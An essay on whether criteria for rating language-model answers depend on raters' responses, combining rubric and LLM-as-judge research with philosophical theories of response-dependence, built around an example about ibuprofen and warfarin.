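# Whether Rating Criteria for Model Outputs Can Be Stated Independently of Raters' Responses

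## How model answers are rated, and four senses of "independent of the raters"

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request. Most requests have no answer key, so researchers use raters to judge the answers. A rater is a person or a second model that reads an answer and gives a verdict on it, such as acceptable or not, seven out of ten, or better than another answer. Researchers compare models by these verdicts, and developers train models on them. Every verdict relies on some idea of a good answer, often written down as criteria, which are single requirements that an answer can meet or fail. The dispute is over whether those criteria can be stated without referring to what raters are disposed to say, or whether "a good answer" only means an answer that raters would call good.

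Suppose that a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows the clotting of blood, asks a model whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache. Raters judge the answer on four criteria:

- (a) it has at most 150 words;
- (b) it correctly says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding;
- (c) it is clear to a reader without medical training;
- (d) it is better than a second answer to the same question.

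The four look alike on a score sheet, but they owe very different amounts to the people who fill it in.

### How a verdict becomes a score

Criteria (a) to (c) could appear in a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points attached, for scoring one answer at a time. Rubrics come from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts their current uses by how finely they divide the assessment. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric yields a score on each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric yields a yes or no on each of many small propositions. HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, uses atomic rubrics.

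The arithmetic is simple. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, a procedure by which language models draft and revise rubrics, give each criterion $c_k$ a weight $w_k$ and let the verdict $v(c_k, y)$ on answer $y$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, v(c_k, y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

They weight a critical criterion at 5, a major one at 3 and a minor one at 1. Suppose the bleeding criterion is critical, clarity major and the word limit minor. An answer that is right about bleeding and within the word limit, but that the rater finds unclear because of its jargon, scores (5 + 1) / 9, or 0.67. If the rater finds the same answer clear, it scores 1, so the judgment about clarity determines a third of the score.

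Working rubrics are more detailed than this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one in full, about a 65-kilogram man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. An answer earns 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, 5 for the right formula, and 4 for explaining why the doctor should correct only part of the deficit at first. A language model wrote these criteria from a reference answer.

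Criterion (d) does not fit in such a list, because no one can apply it to a single answer. It requires pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two answers and picks one. The record of that choice is a preference label. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known recent case, a benchmark from OpenAI. Professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work, such as spreadsheets, slides and reports, without being told whether a model or a fellow professional had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The headline figure is a win rate. Graders rated 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that first round, as good as or better than the human's work. They gave reasons for their choices, and often weighed structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness.

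Models are used as judges mainly because an hour of expert time per comparison is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model judge that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts, but they still recommend human graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a small Gemini model as the judge throughout its main analysis of GDPval tasks, after a check in which the model's decisions matched those of human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. Of the papers from 2025, 46% used model judges, 43% used human evaluation, and only 16% checked the model judge against people.

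What a model judge does can be very bare. In *Rubricon* the judge receives one answer and one criterion, without the patient's question, and returns a single word, yes or no. Applied to criterion (c), that means a model pronounces on whether a text is clear to people without medical training, a group to which it does not belong. (Neither does a physician.)

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure for checking a judge. Evaluators collect several human ratings of each item, combine them into one verdict, called the gold label, and count how often the judge gives the same verdict. If three of five raters find the ibuprofen answer clear and two do not, a majority rule makes "clear" the gold label, and the two dissenting verdicts are left out of the comparison. Guerdan and colleagues argue that many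 items have more than one correct rating, so the dissenting verdicts may not be mistakes.

Scores are also used to train models. In the training method of Gunjal and colleagues, a model writes sixteen answers to each prompt, a model judge scores them against the rubric, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored high. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model in this way on 1,204 health prompts, and it scored 20.5% higher on 500 other prompts than it had before training. Because the model learns to produce what the judge rewards, any flaws in the judge's verdicts will affect its later answers, provided that verdicts can be flawed.

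### Four questions in one word

Writers on rubrics often call their criteria "independent", usually meaning independent of each other. Chen and colleagues require a rubric to break down into mutually independent units. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) aims to create units of measurement that reviewers can adjudicate independently, and its annotators merged or split overlapping criteria so that no medical claim was scored twice. Fourteen clinicians set the benchmark's scope, wrote the criteria, audited the evidence and settled disputes. Independence between criteria is a merit in a rubric, but it has no bearing on whether the criteria depend on people like these clinicians.

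Someone who asks whether a criterion is independent of the raters may be asking any of these questions:

- Constitution: does meeting the criterion consist in raters' responses?
- Wording: can one word the criterion without mentioning those responses?
- Timing: can one fix the criterion before grading any answer?
- Checking: can one find out whether an answer meets it without using raters?

For the ibuprofen answer the four questions get a mixed set of replies.

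| Criterion | Constitution | Wording | Timing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) at most 150 words | Independent | Independent | Independent | Independent: a program can count |
| (b) correct about bleeding | Independent, as far as the drugs go | Independent | Independent | Partly: medical evidence settles the risk, but a rater normally reads the answer |
| (c) clear to a lay reader | Open | Independent of raters, though it names readers | The phrase can come first; its application to cases may not | Partly: a comprehension test on patients needs no rater's opinion |
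| (d) better than a second answer | Open | Independent | The word can come first; what counts as better often comes later | Dependent, in current practice |

The wording column is the least informative of the four, because an author can remove every reference to people from a rubric without changing what its criteria depend on. For example, "pleasant to read" mentions no rater and grammatically describes a text, just as "at most 150 words" does. Yet a text's being pleasant may consist only in people enjoying reading it, in which case the criterion is entirely a matter of readers' responses.

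A quality can also be described in terms of a rater's response even when it doesn't depend on that response. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a clinician compares three to five machine-written notes on the same patient encounter and labels the best and the worst by overall clinical judgement before writing any criteria. Until the criteria are written, the quality being judged can be described only as something like "what this clinician ranks first", which refers entirely to the clinician's response. But the clinician may well be reacting to a fact about the note, such as a missing dose, that would be a fault whether or not anyone noticed it.

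The readers named in criterion (c) are patients, but the raters may be physicians or models. If clarity consists in whether patients understand what they read, then it depends on patients' responses but is independent of the raters, and a panel of physicians could be unanimous and mistaken. Anyone who says that a quality consists in people's responses therefore needs to say which people, and in what conditions.

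Studies that otherwise look alike differ greatly in when their criteria are written. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports a rubric and scoring manual that the researchers fixed before the study began. Each case-specific item is scored from 0 to 2, with a description of what earns each score. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, clinicians judge the answers first and write the rubric afterwards. A rubric counts as valid only if an automated scorer, applying it three separate times, ranks the clinician's favourite answer above the least favourite. The clinician's earlier verdict is therefore the standard for the rubric, and a rubric that disagreed with it, even for good medical reasons, would fail.

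Tkachenko and colleagues also let answers shape the criteria. In one step a model writes the weakest answer it can that still passes the current rubric, a second model call lists its defects, and a third turns those defects into new criteria. In a later step they delete any criterion that a weaker model's answers pass more often than a stronger model's, by a margin of over ten percentage points. The date a criterion was written does not show whether it is about anyone's responses. Adding the warning about bleeding to the ibuprofen rubric after seeing an answer that left it out would not make that criterion about responses, and a committee can write "pleasant to read" into a manual a year before the first answer arrives. Requiring criteria to be "fixed in advance" may therefore exclude little. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese online consultations, the rubrics are final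 before any evaluation uses them, but they become final when the reviewing physicians have no further changes to request.

*MedRealMM* scores its length limits by rule, and criterion (a) can be checked the same way. Gunjal and colleagues treat the automatic checks used in mathematics and programming, such as matching a known answer or running test cases, as the special case in which a rubric has one criterion. Criterion (b) is harder to check because it involves two questions. The first is whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone on warfarin, which depends on medical evidence. The second is whether the answer says so, for example if it states that the two drugs "can interact". At present, a person or a model has to read the answer to decide.

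Even then, absolute scores depend on the judge as well as the rubric, as Tkachenko and colleagues found when they checked their own results. Three model judges scored the same saved answers against the same physician-written criteria. The answers of the *Rubricon*-trained model averaged 0.74 with one judge, 0.68 with another and 0.57 with the third. All three judges still ranked this model above one trained on a rival method's rubrics, which was the comparison the experiment was designed to test.

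There may be a fact about whether the answers met the criteria even when such figures show that raters disagree, just as a bath has a definite temperature even when three inaccurate thermometers give different readings. Conversely, a criterion may depend on people's responses even when those responses can be predicted from the text alone. A program might predict very accurately, from sentence length and vocabulary, which texts patients understand, and clarity could still consist in the patients' understanding.

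### If quality is what raters say

Of the four questions, constitution has the largest consequences. If being the better answer consists in being the one the raters prefer, the raters as a group cannot be wrong about which answer is better, because there is no separate fact for them to get wrong. A single rater can still err by misreading or by voting differently from the rest.

If quality is whatever raters say it is, a familiar complaint about training on preferences loses much of its sense. Gunjal and colleagues repeat the finding that models trained to predict preference labels tend to pick up superficial features, such as answer length and annotators' biases. "Bias" implies a standard from which the annotators depart. But if all the raters like long answers, then on this view long answers are better, and a model that favours them has learned correctly. To keep the complaint, one must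 hold either that raters can be wrong about quality, or that quality is defined by the responses of other raters, or of the same raters given more time and information. Philosophers use conditions of this kind to test whether judgements determine a property or track it.

How to read a model judge's agreement rate also depends on whether experts' verdicts make an answer good or are only evidence of its quality. If a judge agrees with experts 66% of the time, the remaining disagreements all count against the judge on the first view, but on the second the judge may have been right in some of them. The same applies to disagreements with gold labels. On either view, adding raters to the panel gives a better estimate of what raters in general say. It improves the estimate of quality only if quality is whatever raters say it is, or if their errors tend to cancel out.

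"What the raters say" may also refer to more than one thing. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written answers supplied with HealthBench do not score highly on its expert-written rubrics. Experts' answers and their criteria are both expert responses, and here they conflict. Anyone who holds that expert responses constitute quality has to specify which ones do, and it is hard to see how they could choose without relying on some idea of quality.

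Five raters with no training in pharmacology might all prefer a warm, well-written reply that tells the patient to go ahead and take the ibuprofen. They would be wrong about criterion (b), because the drugs' effects on the patient don't depend on the raters' opinion. It is harder to say whether they would also be wrong about criterion (d). Anyone who thinks they would be must explain what makes the other answer better, other than raters preferring it. The alternative is either to accept that the better answer is the one that may put the patient in hospital, or to appeal to what the five raters would have said had they known about the bleeding.

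## Do raters' judgments fix quality or track it?

If five raters would have preferred the other answer had they known about the bleeding, their informed verdict might be what makes that answer better, or they might only be recognizing that it already was. Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* raises the same question about piety. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but Euthyphro thinks an act is pious because the gods love it, while Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is pious.

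The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this disagreement the Euthyphro contrast and devised a test to decide which side is right about a given quality. Ali Hossein Khani works through the test in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*.

Agreement figures cannot show whether raters' judgments fix quality or track it. Suppose a panel picked the better answer every time. Euthyphro's side would expect that record because they think the panel's choice makes an answer better. Socrates' side would also expect it if the panel had good judgment. Wright therefore looks for the difference in the concept, and in particular in how much someone can know about the link between the quality and people's judgments just by understanding the word.

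### The equations and the four conditions

Wright starts from what he calls the basic equation, in which $S$ is a judge and $F$ is a quality:

$$x \text{ is } F \;\leftrightarrow\; S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is } F, \text{ under certain conditions}$$

The conditions matter because no one thinks that whatever seems red to anybody is red. For colour, Wright requires a surface in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in the light of a cloudy summer noon. The observer must be attentive, have normal eyesight, possess the concept of the colour and have no doubt that these conditions hold. A judgment formed in such conditions is a best judgment.

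A chameleon is enough to break the basic equation. Suppose that a red chameleon is sitting in the dark on a green cloth. A judge needs light, so someone switches on a lamp, and the chameleon turns green. The judge now correctly calls it green. According to the basic equation it must have been green in the dark as well, since "green" is what a judge would have said in good conditions. But it was red, and it changed only because someone set up the good conditions. Wright's solution is to move the conditions to the front, which gives the provisional equation:

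$$\text{conditions are optimal} \;\rightarrow\; (x \text{ is } F \;\leftrightarrow\; S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is } F)$$

This no longer implies anything about the chameleon in the dark. Hindriks (2006) points out in *Acceptance-dependence* that this is also a drawback, because it does not specify what is $F$ when conditions are not normal.

A test can change how a person reads a text. A patient who skims the ibuprofen answer at home may miss the warning, then find it when a researcher asks what the answer says about bleeding. Finding the warning when asked does not show that the answer was clear to the patient at home.

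A true provisional equation still leaves the Euthyphro contrast open. Best judgments may determine which things are $F$, or they may only track it. Wright holds that they determine it, and that the concept is judgment-dependent, only if the equation meets four conditions:

- A priority: anyone who has the concept can know by reflection that the equation is true, without gathering evidence.
- Substantiality: the optimal conditions have real content. "Whatever it takes to judge correctly" would make the equation true of any quality at all.
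- Independence: the optimal conditions do not presuppose facts about which things are $F$. If they do, something other than the judgments has already settled those facts.
- Extremal condition: nothing explains why the equation meets the other three conditions better than the hypothesis that judgments determine which things are $F$.

The course notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) explain the reason for the a priority condition most clearly. If people could establish the equation only through evidence, they could conceive of its being false, for instance by conceiving of a thing that is $F$ although the best judges would miss it. Anyone who conceives of that already thinks of the quality as independent of the judges.

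Wright added the extremal condition because of cases like pain. If a woman understands the word "pain" and judges that she is in pain, then she is, and anyone can know this by reflection. But her judgment doesn't create the pain. She is right because she feels it, and this is a better explanation of why her judgment matches the fact than the idea that judging makes it so.

Colour meets all four conditions on Wright's account. One can describe the light and the observer's eyesight without saying what colour anything is. The observer must have the concept of red, but Wright allows this because he is not trying to define red in other terms.

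Shape fails Wright's test. An observer who wants to know whether something is pear-shaped has to look at it from several sides, which takes time, so the conditions must require the object to keep its shape meanwhile, and that presupposes a fact about its shape. Wright considers avoiding this problem by posting several observers around the object at once, but he finds a deeper one in measurement. People check shapes with rulers as well as by eye, and the ruler takes precedence. They know only from experience that what looks square to a careful observer usually measures square, so the equation for shape is not a priori.

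A property can depend on people's judgments without changing whenever those judgments change. On Wright's view, grass would still be green if everyone became colour-blind tomorrow, because the judgments that count are those of normal observers as they actually are now. Someone who thinks that raters determine quality could likewise say that the dispositions of today's raters fix the standard, even if later raters come to love flattery. Philosophers call this device rigidification. It protects the standard against later changes of taste, but not against a love of flattery that today's raters already have.

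Wright's account is one of several that tie concepts to people's responses. Mark Johnston coined the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts with an a priori link to such responses, which may be feelings or perceptions as well as judgments. In the version Johnston explored, a quality of this kind is a disposition: something is $F$ if and only if it is disposed to produce a certain response in certain subjects under certain conditions. A text's clarity would then be its tendency to produce understanding. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, defends an alternative in which "red" may refer to a physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light, and people's responses explain only how the word came to refer to that property. On this account, clarity would be whatever produces the understanding, perhaps short sentences and familiar words.

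### Length, bleeding and clarity

The word limit in criterion (a) behaves like shape. An attentive rater might judge that an answer of 158 words has about 140, and counting would show the mistake. One could add to the optimal conditions that the rater counts correctly, but the word "correctly" would make the equation trivial. People do decide some matters, such as whether "over-the-counter" is one word or three. Wright, in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, a lecture from 1987, compares language to a machine that people built and says that "once built, it runs by itself". On that picture, once people have settled what a word is, the answer has 158 words whether or not anyone judges its length.

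Criterion (b) fails the a priori condition even more plainly. No one can tell from the meaning of "raises the risk of bleeding" that pharmacologists will recognise every drug that does so, even if they are attentive and have the best evidence of their day. Two drugs can interact for years before anyone suspects it. If we stipulate that the experts have all possible evidence and draw the right conclusions from it, the optimal conditions become "whatever it takes" to get the answer right. Experts are the right people to ask about warfarin and ibuprofen because their opinions track the risk fairly well.

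Whether the answer states the risk is a separate matter, and it depends on what the words mean to speakers of the language. It therefore depends on people, but not on the particular raters.

Criterion (c), clarity to a lay reader, is different again. In the general scheme of *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995), a response-dependent account identifies an attribute with the disposition to produce specified responses in specified beings under specified conditions. These beings need not be raters. For clarity, the natural choices are understanding as the response, adults without medical training as the beings, and a single reading of the answer at their usual speed as the conditions.

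Readers can judge that they have understood a text when they have not. A patient may read an answer that warns against taking two drugs together, feel sure of having followed it, and still believe the combination is safe. The patient's judgment that the text is clear would be wrong, even if it was sincere and attentive. Clarity therefore depends on readers' responses but is not judgment-dependent in Wright's sense, even if the readers themselves are the judges.

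A researcher can test whether the answer is clear by giving it to, say, 20 patients and then asking them what might happen to someone who takes both drugs. If 18 of them can explain the risk, that is good evidence that the text is clear to people like them, whatever a panel of physicians thought of the style. If only six can, the text is probably not clear. Physicians who rate clarity are in effect predicting these results, so a researcher can check their ratings against what patients understood.

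The conditions for such a test are substantive, and one can describe them without assuming that any text is clear. Describing them does require assuming that the answer has a definite meaning, since otherwise no one could tell understanding from misunderstanding, but a text with a definite meaning can still be obscure.

The scheme does not settle whose understanding counts, or how many readers have to understand the answer. An answer that is clear to 18 out of 20 retired teachers may confuse most patients who struggle with reading. No comprehension test can show which group a criterion should be about, so whoever writes the criterion has to choose.

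### Describing a good judge without evaluative terms

For criterion (d), one can start by listing the conditions for a best judgment, as Wright does for colour. The rater has read both answers carefully, knows what ibuprofen does to someone on warfarin, knows who asked the question and why, is not tired, and has nothing to gain from either choice. These conditions can all be stated without calling anything good or better.

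Suppose that two raters meet all these conditions and disagree. One prefers a blunt warning in four lines, and the other prefers a longer reply with the same warning and a list of signs of bleeding to watch for. The provisional equation is supposed to hold for every judge who meets the conditions, so the blunt answer would be both better and not better. The equation can be true only if everyone who meets the conditions agrees, and no one can know that by reflecting on the word "better". The professionals who compared work for GDPval often disagreed. More time or information might have led them to agree, but that is an empirical guess, and the a priority condition rules out relying on one.

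One might also require the rater to have good judgment, as Wright does in ethics. His example is the judgment that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. The judge examines Jones's motives and the consequences Jones could foresee, makes no mistake about logic or non-moral facts, considers everything morally relevant and pays full attention. A callous person could apparently do most of this and still get the answer wrong, so Wright also requires the judge to be morally suitable, for example by accepting the right moral principles.

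According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requirement violates two of the four conditions. It violates independence because one needs moral facts to decide who is suitable, and substantiality because a judge with all the right principles seems bound to judge correctly. The phrase "everything morally relevant" looks suspect for similar reasons. A judge of colour needs good eyes and good light, and one can check both without deciding what colour the object is, whereas whether someone qualifies as a moral judge is partly a moral question.

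Descriptions of good raters have the same weakness, though some of the usual terms can be defined independently of answer quality. "Experienced" might mean that the rater has spent ten years in a clinic for patients on warfarin, and "unbiased" might mean that the rater doesn't know which model wrote which answer. But a rater who meets both definitions may still give too much weight to a friendly tone, and no one can say how much is too much without already having a view about which answers are better.

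Wright concluded that moral qualities resemble neither colour nor shape. Shape, motion and position help explain one another and why people's beliefs about them are usually right. Wright could see no comparable explanatory role for moral value. The quality of a medical answer has more of an explanatory role, because an answer that omits the warning can lead to a haemorrhage, and that risk is a large part of what is wrong with it.

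In *Primary and Secondary Values*, McGinn argues that some moral values are objective and absolute, while others are subjective and relative. The qualities that make an answer good plausibly divide in a similar way, with medical safety being objective and a pleasant tone subjective. But this division would not settle how much pleasantness makes up for a given amount of risk, which a verdict of "better overall" requires.

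Wright's treatment of intention suggests how to keep suitability out of the conditions. If a woman judges that she intends to go shopping, she normally does intend to, unless she is deceiving herself. The condition "she is not deceiving herself" looks like another version of "whatever it takes", because it excludes an open-ended list of ways to be wrong. Wright removes it from the conditions and presumes it is true until there is evidence against it. The woman's judgments then determine her intentions by default, but evidence of self-deception can override them.

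A similar presumption that every rater is suitable until there is evidence otherwise would not settle a disagreement between two raters, because it would favour both equally. Intentions don't raise this problem, because only one person has this authority over a given intention. Miller (2009), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, argues more broadly that Wright's defence of the view about intention would also make the truth about shape judgment-dependent. If so, the defence removes the distinction between colour and shape that Wright meant to preserve.

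A procedure for settling disagreements might work better than a description of the judge. Pettit (2023), in *Reply to critics the birth of ethics*, imagines a community whose members develop ethical concepts. When they disagree, they look for something that distracted or disturbed one of them, identifying such influences case by case rather than from a list agreed in advance. His critic Adam Lerner doubted that people could agree on the influences, because their positions on an issue are likely to determine what they regard as a distraction. Pettit accepted that advance agreement is unlikely and claimed only that the practice gives people reason to hope for convergence on some questions.

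Raters do something like this when they meet to discuss a disputed item and one admits to having skimmed the longer answer. Such meetings will resolve some disagreements about the ibuprofen answers. But if each rater leaves still convinced that the other overvalues brevity or detail, the procedure has produced no joint verdict that could make one answer better than the other.

An account of quality can also include an evaluative word explicitly. Koons, in *Response Dependence*, describes non-reductive accounts on which an action is morally right if and only if it merits a certain response. By analogy, the better answer is the one that merits preference. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't support the view that raters' dispositions fix quality, because a whole panel can prefer an answer that doesn't merit preference.

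### Ideal raters

A developer who distrusts actual raters may still hope that ideal raters could supply the standard. The classic proposal is in David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of true judges of art, who have good sense and delicate perception, are practiced, have made comparisons, and are free of prejudice. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, from a 1952 paper, judges moral questions. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine everything vividly, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

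Lewis (1989) lists the view in Firth's paper among those related to the dispositional theory of value. Lewis's own version starts from people more or less as they are. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible, and to value something is to want to want it.

Some of Hume's requirements meet the substantiality condition better than others. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste the same wine. One detects leather and the other iron, and everyone laughs at them until the empty barrel turns out to contain a key on a leather strap. A researcher could similarly test raters by deleting a dose from a clinical note and seeing who notices, without judging how good the note is. Freedom from prejudice is harder to test because the researcher must first decide whether, for example, a taste for reassuring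 answers is a prejudice or a sensible response to frightened patients.

Firth avoided moral terms in describing his observer, so his proposal comes closer to passing. But perfect knowledge and a lack of passion may not settle how to weigh a blunt warning against a detailed one. If two ideal observers could disagree about that, the contradiction in the provisional equation returns. Ideal observers also aren't available to rate outputs, so verdicts from actual raters would only be evidence of what an ideal observer would prefer. A developer who adopts this standard therefore concedes that actual raters can be wrong.

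Lewis's raters would have to imagine in detail both an evening with an untreated headache and a night in hospital with internal bleeding. This requirement is substantive, and it might well change the minds of the five raters who liked the warm reply. Even after imagining both, different populations may value different things, in which case an answer might be better relative to one population and worse relative to another.

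In 2005, David Enoch raised a more general problem for such theories by asking why they idealise at all. People usually trust an informed judge over an ignorant one because information helps a judge find out how things are. If raters' responses are what make an answer better, there is no prior fact for the information to help them find, so it is unclear why the informed response should count for more.

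Wright does not face this problem with colour, because he requires only statistically normal observers in normal conditions. The same approach to rating would give authority to typical raters, who may know little about warfarin, so the standard may favour the dangerous reply. A defender of raters' authority can avoid this by appealing to ideal raters instead, but the reason for idealising them seems to be that they are better at tracking quality.

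Marko Jurjako answers Enoch by offering his idealised account of normative reasons as a revision of ordinary thought, one that avoids the puzzles about mind-independent norms while allowing that some normative judgments are true. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, is sympathetic to response-dependence but finds this answer unsatisfying. He suggests that people need the concept of a moral reason because they want to talk about what matters independently of their attitudes, so a revision that removes this independence may defeat the purpose of having the concept. The suggestion applies easily to medical advice. A patient who asks for the better answer presumably wants the one that will serve their health, and is not particularly interested in anyone's attitudes to it.

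Sun also notices that Jurjako's account of reasons uses a normative word, "rational." On this account, a reason is a fact that an agent would be disposed to act on when rational. If being rational is itself an irreducibly normative property, the account includes the kind of property it was meant to explain. An account of quality that refers to "a reasonable rater" would raise the same suspicion.

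### The missing-explanation argument

*Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* sets out a different objection to accounts of this type, Johnston's missing-explanation argument. It relies on the principle that if $q$ is true because $p$ is true, and $p$ is a priori equivalent to $p^*$, then $q$ is also true because $p^*$ is true. Suppose John believes an apple is red because it is red. This is a causal explanation of his belief. If red is judgment-dependent, "the apple is red" is a priori equivalent to "anyone who sees the apple in suitable conditions believes that it is red". The principle then implies that John believes the apple is red because anyone who sees it in suitable conditions believes that it is. But this does not explain how John acquired his belief, so Johnston concludes that the equivalence is not a priori.

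The argument has no force against concepts for which the original explanation was never available. "It nauseates him because it is nauseating" explains little, so "nauseating" may well be response-dependent. Euthyphro's view of piety is more vulnerable to the argument, and *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) outlines how it applies. If the gods love an act because it is pious, its piety can hardly consist in their loving it.

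For criterion (b), the argument confirms the earlier result. A careful rater marks the answer as correct about bleeding because it is correct, and this is a real explanation. It is less clear whether "the raters preferred the second answer because it was better" explains anything. Some people will take it as an explanation, while others will think it resembles the nauseating case and ask what the raters liked. The dispute is over whether "it was better" adds anything to a list of features the raters liked, such as structure or accuracy, so the argument is weaker against raters' authority over (d) than against a response-dependent account of red.

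One reply to Johnston rejects his principle that a priori equivalents are always interchangeable in causal explanations. A closed figure with straight sides has three corners if and only if it has three sides, and anyone can know this by reflection. Yet if a machine counts corners and beeps at three, it beeps because the figure has three corners. It seems wrong to say that it beeps because the figure has three sides. If the principle is false, Johnston's argument fails.

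Pettit has another reply, which follows from his view that "red" refers to a physical property. That property causes red things to look red, so they look red because they are red, and the link between the word and people's responses can still be a priori. This also works for clarity if clear texts share features that make patients understand them. The reply is less promising for "better overall", because there may be no single feature, or manageable set of features, behind every reasonable preference for one answer over another.

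Johnston also suspects that Wright's test is circular. A belief that something is red can help determine which things are red only if the belief already has content, and therefore already has conditions under which it is true. Similarly, a rater's verdict that an answer is "better" cannot give the word its meaning if the verdict has no meaning until the word does. A developer could escape the circle by treating the rater's response as a bare choice, such as a click on the left or right answer, which requires no concept of quality. But the clicks then determine only which answer the rater chose, and the developer needs a further premise to conclude that the chosen answer is better.

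### Criteria that exist because someone adopted them

Some criteria do depend on people's say-so, but in a way that has little to do with ideal judges. Hindriks discusses concepts such as money. Shells are money in a society if enough of its members accept them as money, and they cease to be money when people stop accepting them. He calls such concepts acceptance-dependent and distinguishes three forms:

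- Acceptance by a group: something is $F$ in a given context if and only if a group in that context accepts it as $F$, as with shell money.
- Declaration by an authority: something is $F$ in a given context if and only if an authority declares that it is, as in a game where a goal is simply whatever the referee calls a goal.
- Acceptance of a rule: something is $F$ in a given context if and only if it is $F$ according to a rule that a group accepts or an authority has declared to be in force.

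Unlike colour, money depends on people's actual responses, so nothing is money in a place where no one has accepted anything as money. A tomato that no one ever sees can still be red, because a normal observer would judge it red in normal conditions.

Criteria that an organisation sets as policy fit the rule form well. Suppose a health service requires every answer about medicines to tell the patient to consult a pharmacist. An answer without that advice breaks the rule there, though it might be acceptable in another service. The raters who enforce the rule did not create it, and they can misapply it by misreading the answer or misremembering the policy. The managers who adopted the rule could be persuaded to drop it, whereas negotiation could not change how ibuprofen affects a patient taking warfarin. Hindriks treats a rule's sensitivity to negotiation as a mark of acceptance-dependence.

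A single criterion often depends on both a decision and a fact that no one decided. The health service sets the limit at 150 words, but whether an answer keeps to it depends on the answer's length. In criterion (c), someone decides which patients count as lay readers, but not whether those patients understand the answer. People also decide how many points each criterion in a rubric is worth, for example by making a critical criterion worth five times as much as a minor one.

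Many projects also have an adjudicator who rules on unclear cases, such as whether "can interact" is enough to state the risk of bleeding. Hindriks's analysis of what makes American laws constitutional fits this arrangement. On this analysis, a law is constitutional if it does not conflict with the constitution and the Supreme Court has not, in normal conditions, declared it unconstitutional. The text settles the plain cases, and actual rulings settle the cases it leaves open. Conditions are normal only if the judges consider the relevant information with due care and take no bribes. If a goal is simply whatever the referee calls a goal, the referee has more power than these judges, because even a bribed referee's call changes the score. An adjudicator of ratings could have either kind of authority, but a careless ruling counts only under the referee's kind.

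Popularity also depends on actual responses, but it isn't acceptance-dependent. On Hindriks's analysis, something is popular in a given context if and only if many people there like it, and no authority can make it popular by declaring that it is. "Preferred by most of this panel" is a similar property. The panel's responses constitute it even if conditions aren't ideal, so Euthyphro's view is right about it. Problems arise when someone takes it to mean "better".

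Adopting a rule settles whether an answer complies, but not whether the rule is good. The health service could adopt a rule that answers must never alarm the patient. A reply that didn't mention the risk of bleeding would then comply, but it would still be a bad answer for someone on warfarin.

### Ground truth and the people who produce it

In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that ground truth in machine learning does not exist independently of the minds of algorithm developers and the workers who annotate data. "Ground truth" usually means the labels against which researchers measure a model's output. Smart and colleagues describe a process in which experts and developers form definitions and pass them on to annotators, who seldom get a chance to challenge them.

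The claim is true of the labels, which exist only because someone collected and recorded verdicts. It is often true of the categories too. If a developer chooses the level of risk that separates "safe" answers from "unsafe" ones, those categories are acceptance-dependent. But if annotators can rarely challenge the definitions, the categories depend much more on the people who commission the labels than on those who apply them.

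If the claim is about what the labels describe, it is false at least for criterion (b), where the labels record opinions about a risk that exists whatever the raters think. Clarity also depends on the readers, who are usually neither developers nor annotators, and the claim leaves them out.

Smart and colleagues focus mainly on social categories, where their claim is stronger. They draw on the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea that people adopt the classifications available to them as part of their sense of self, which in turn changes the categories. Labels for people's identities can therefore affect what they describe, which a label for a drug interaction cannot do.

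A defender of the broad claim could point out that people also invented the phrase "risk of bleeding" and could have drawn its boundaries elsewhere. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a parallel argument about evaluative language, which starts from the idea that other communities might have used words like "good" for different properties. The paper replies that only the choice of property depends on the speakers, as it does for every word, and that the property itself may be entirely independent of them.

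On this view, people decide what "states the risk" means, and after that, whether a text meets the criterion doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. In the 1987 lecture, Wright says that anyone who accepts this view must explain how the correct use of an expression can differ from what people are inclined to say. That is hard to explain if, as Saul Kripke argued, a person's dispositions cannot distinguish correct uses of a word from errors.

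## How a written criterion is applied to a particular answer

Kripke's argument is about the step from a general rule to a new case, which raters take whenever they use a rubric. Under criterion (c), raters judge whether an answer is clear to a reader without medical training. Suppose a model produces this answer for the patient on warfarin: "Avoid ibuprofen while you take warfarin, because together they can cause a GI bleed. Paracetamol is usually safer. If the headache lasts, call your anticoagulation clinic."

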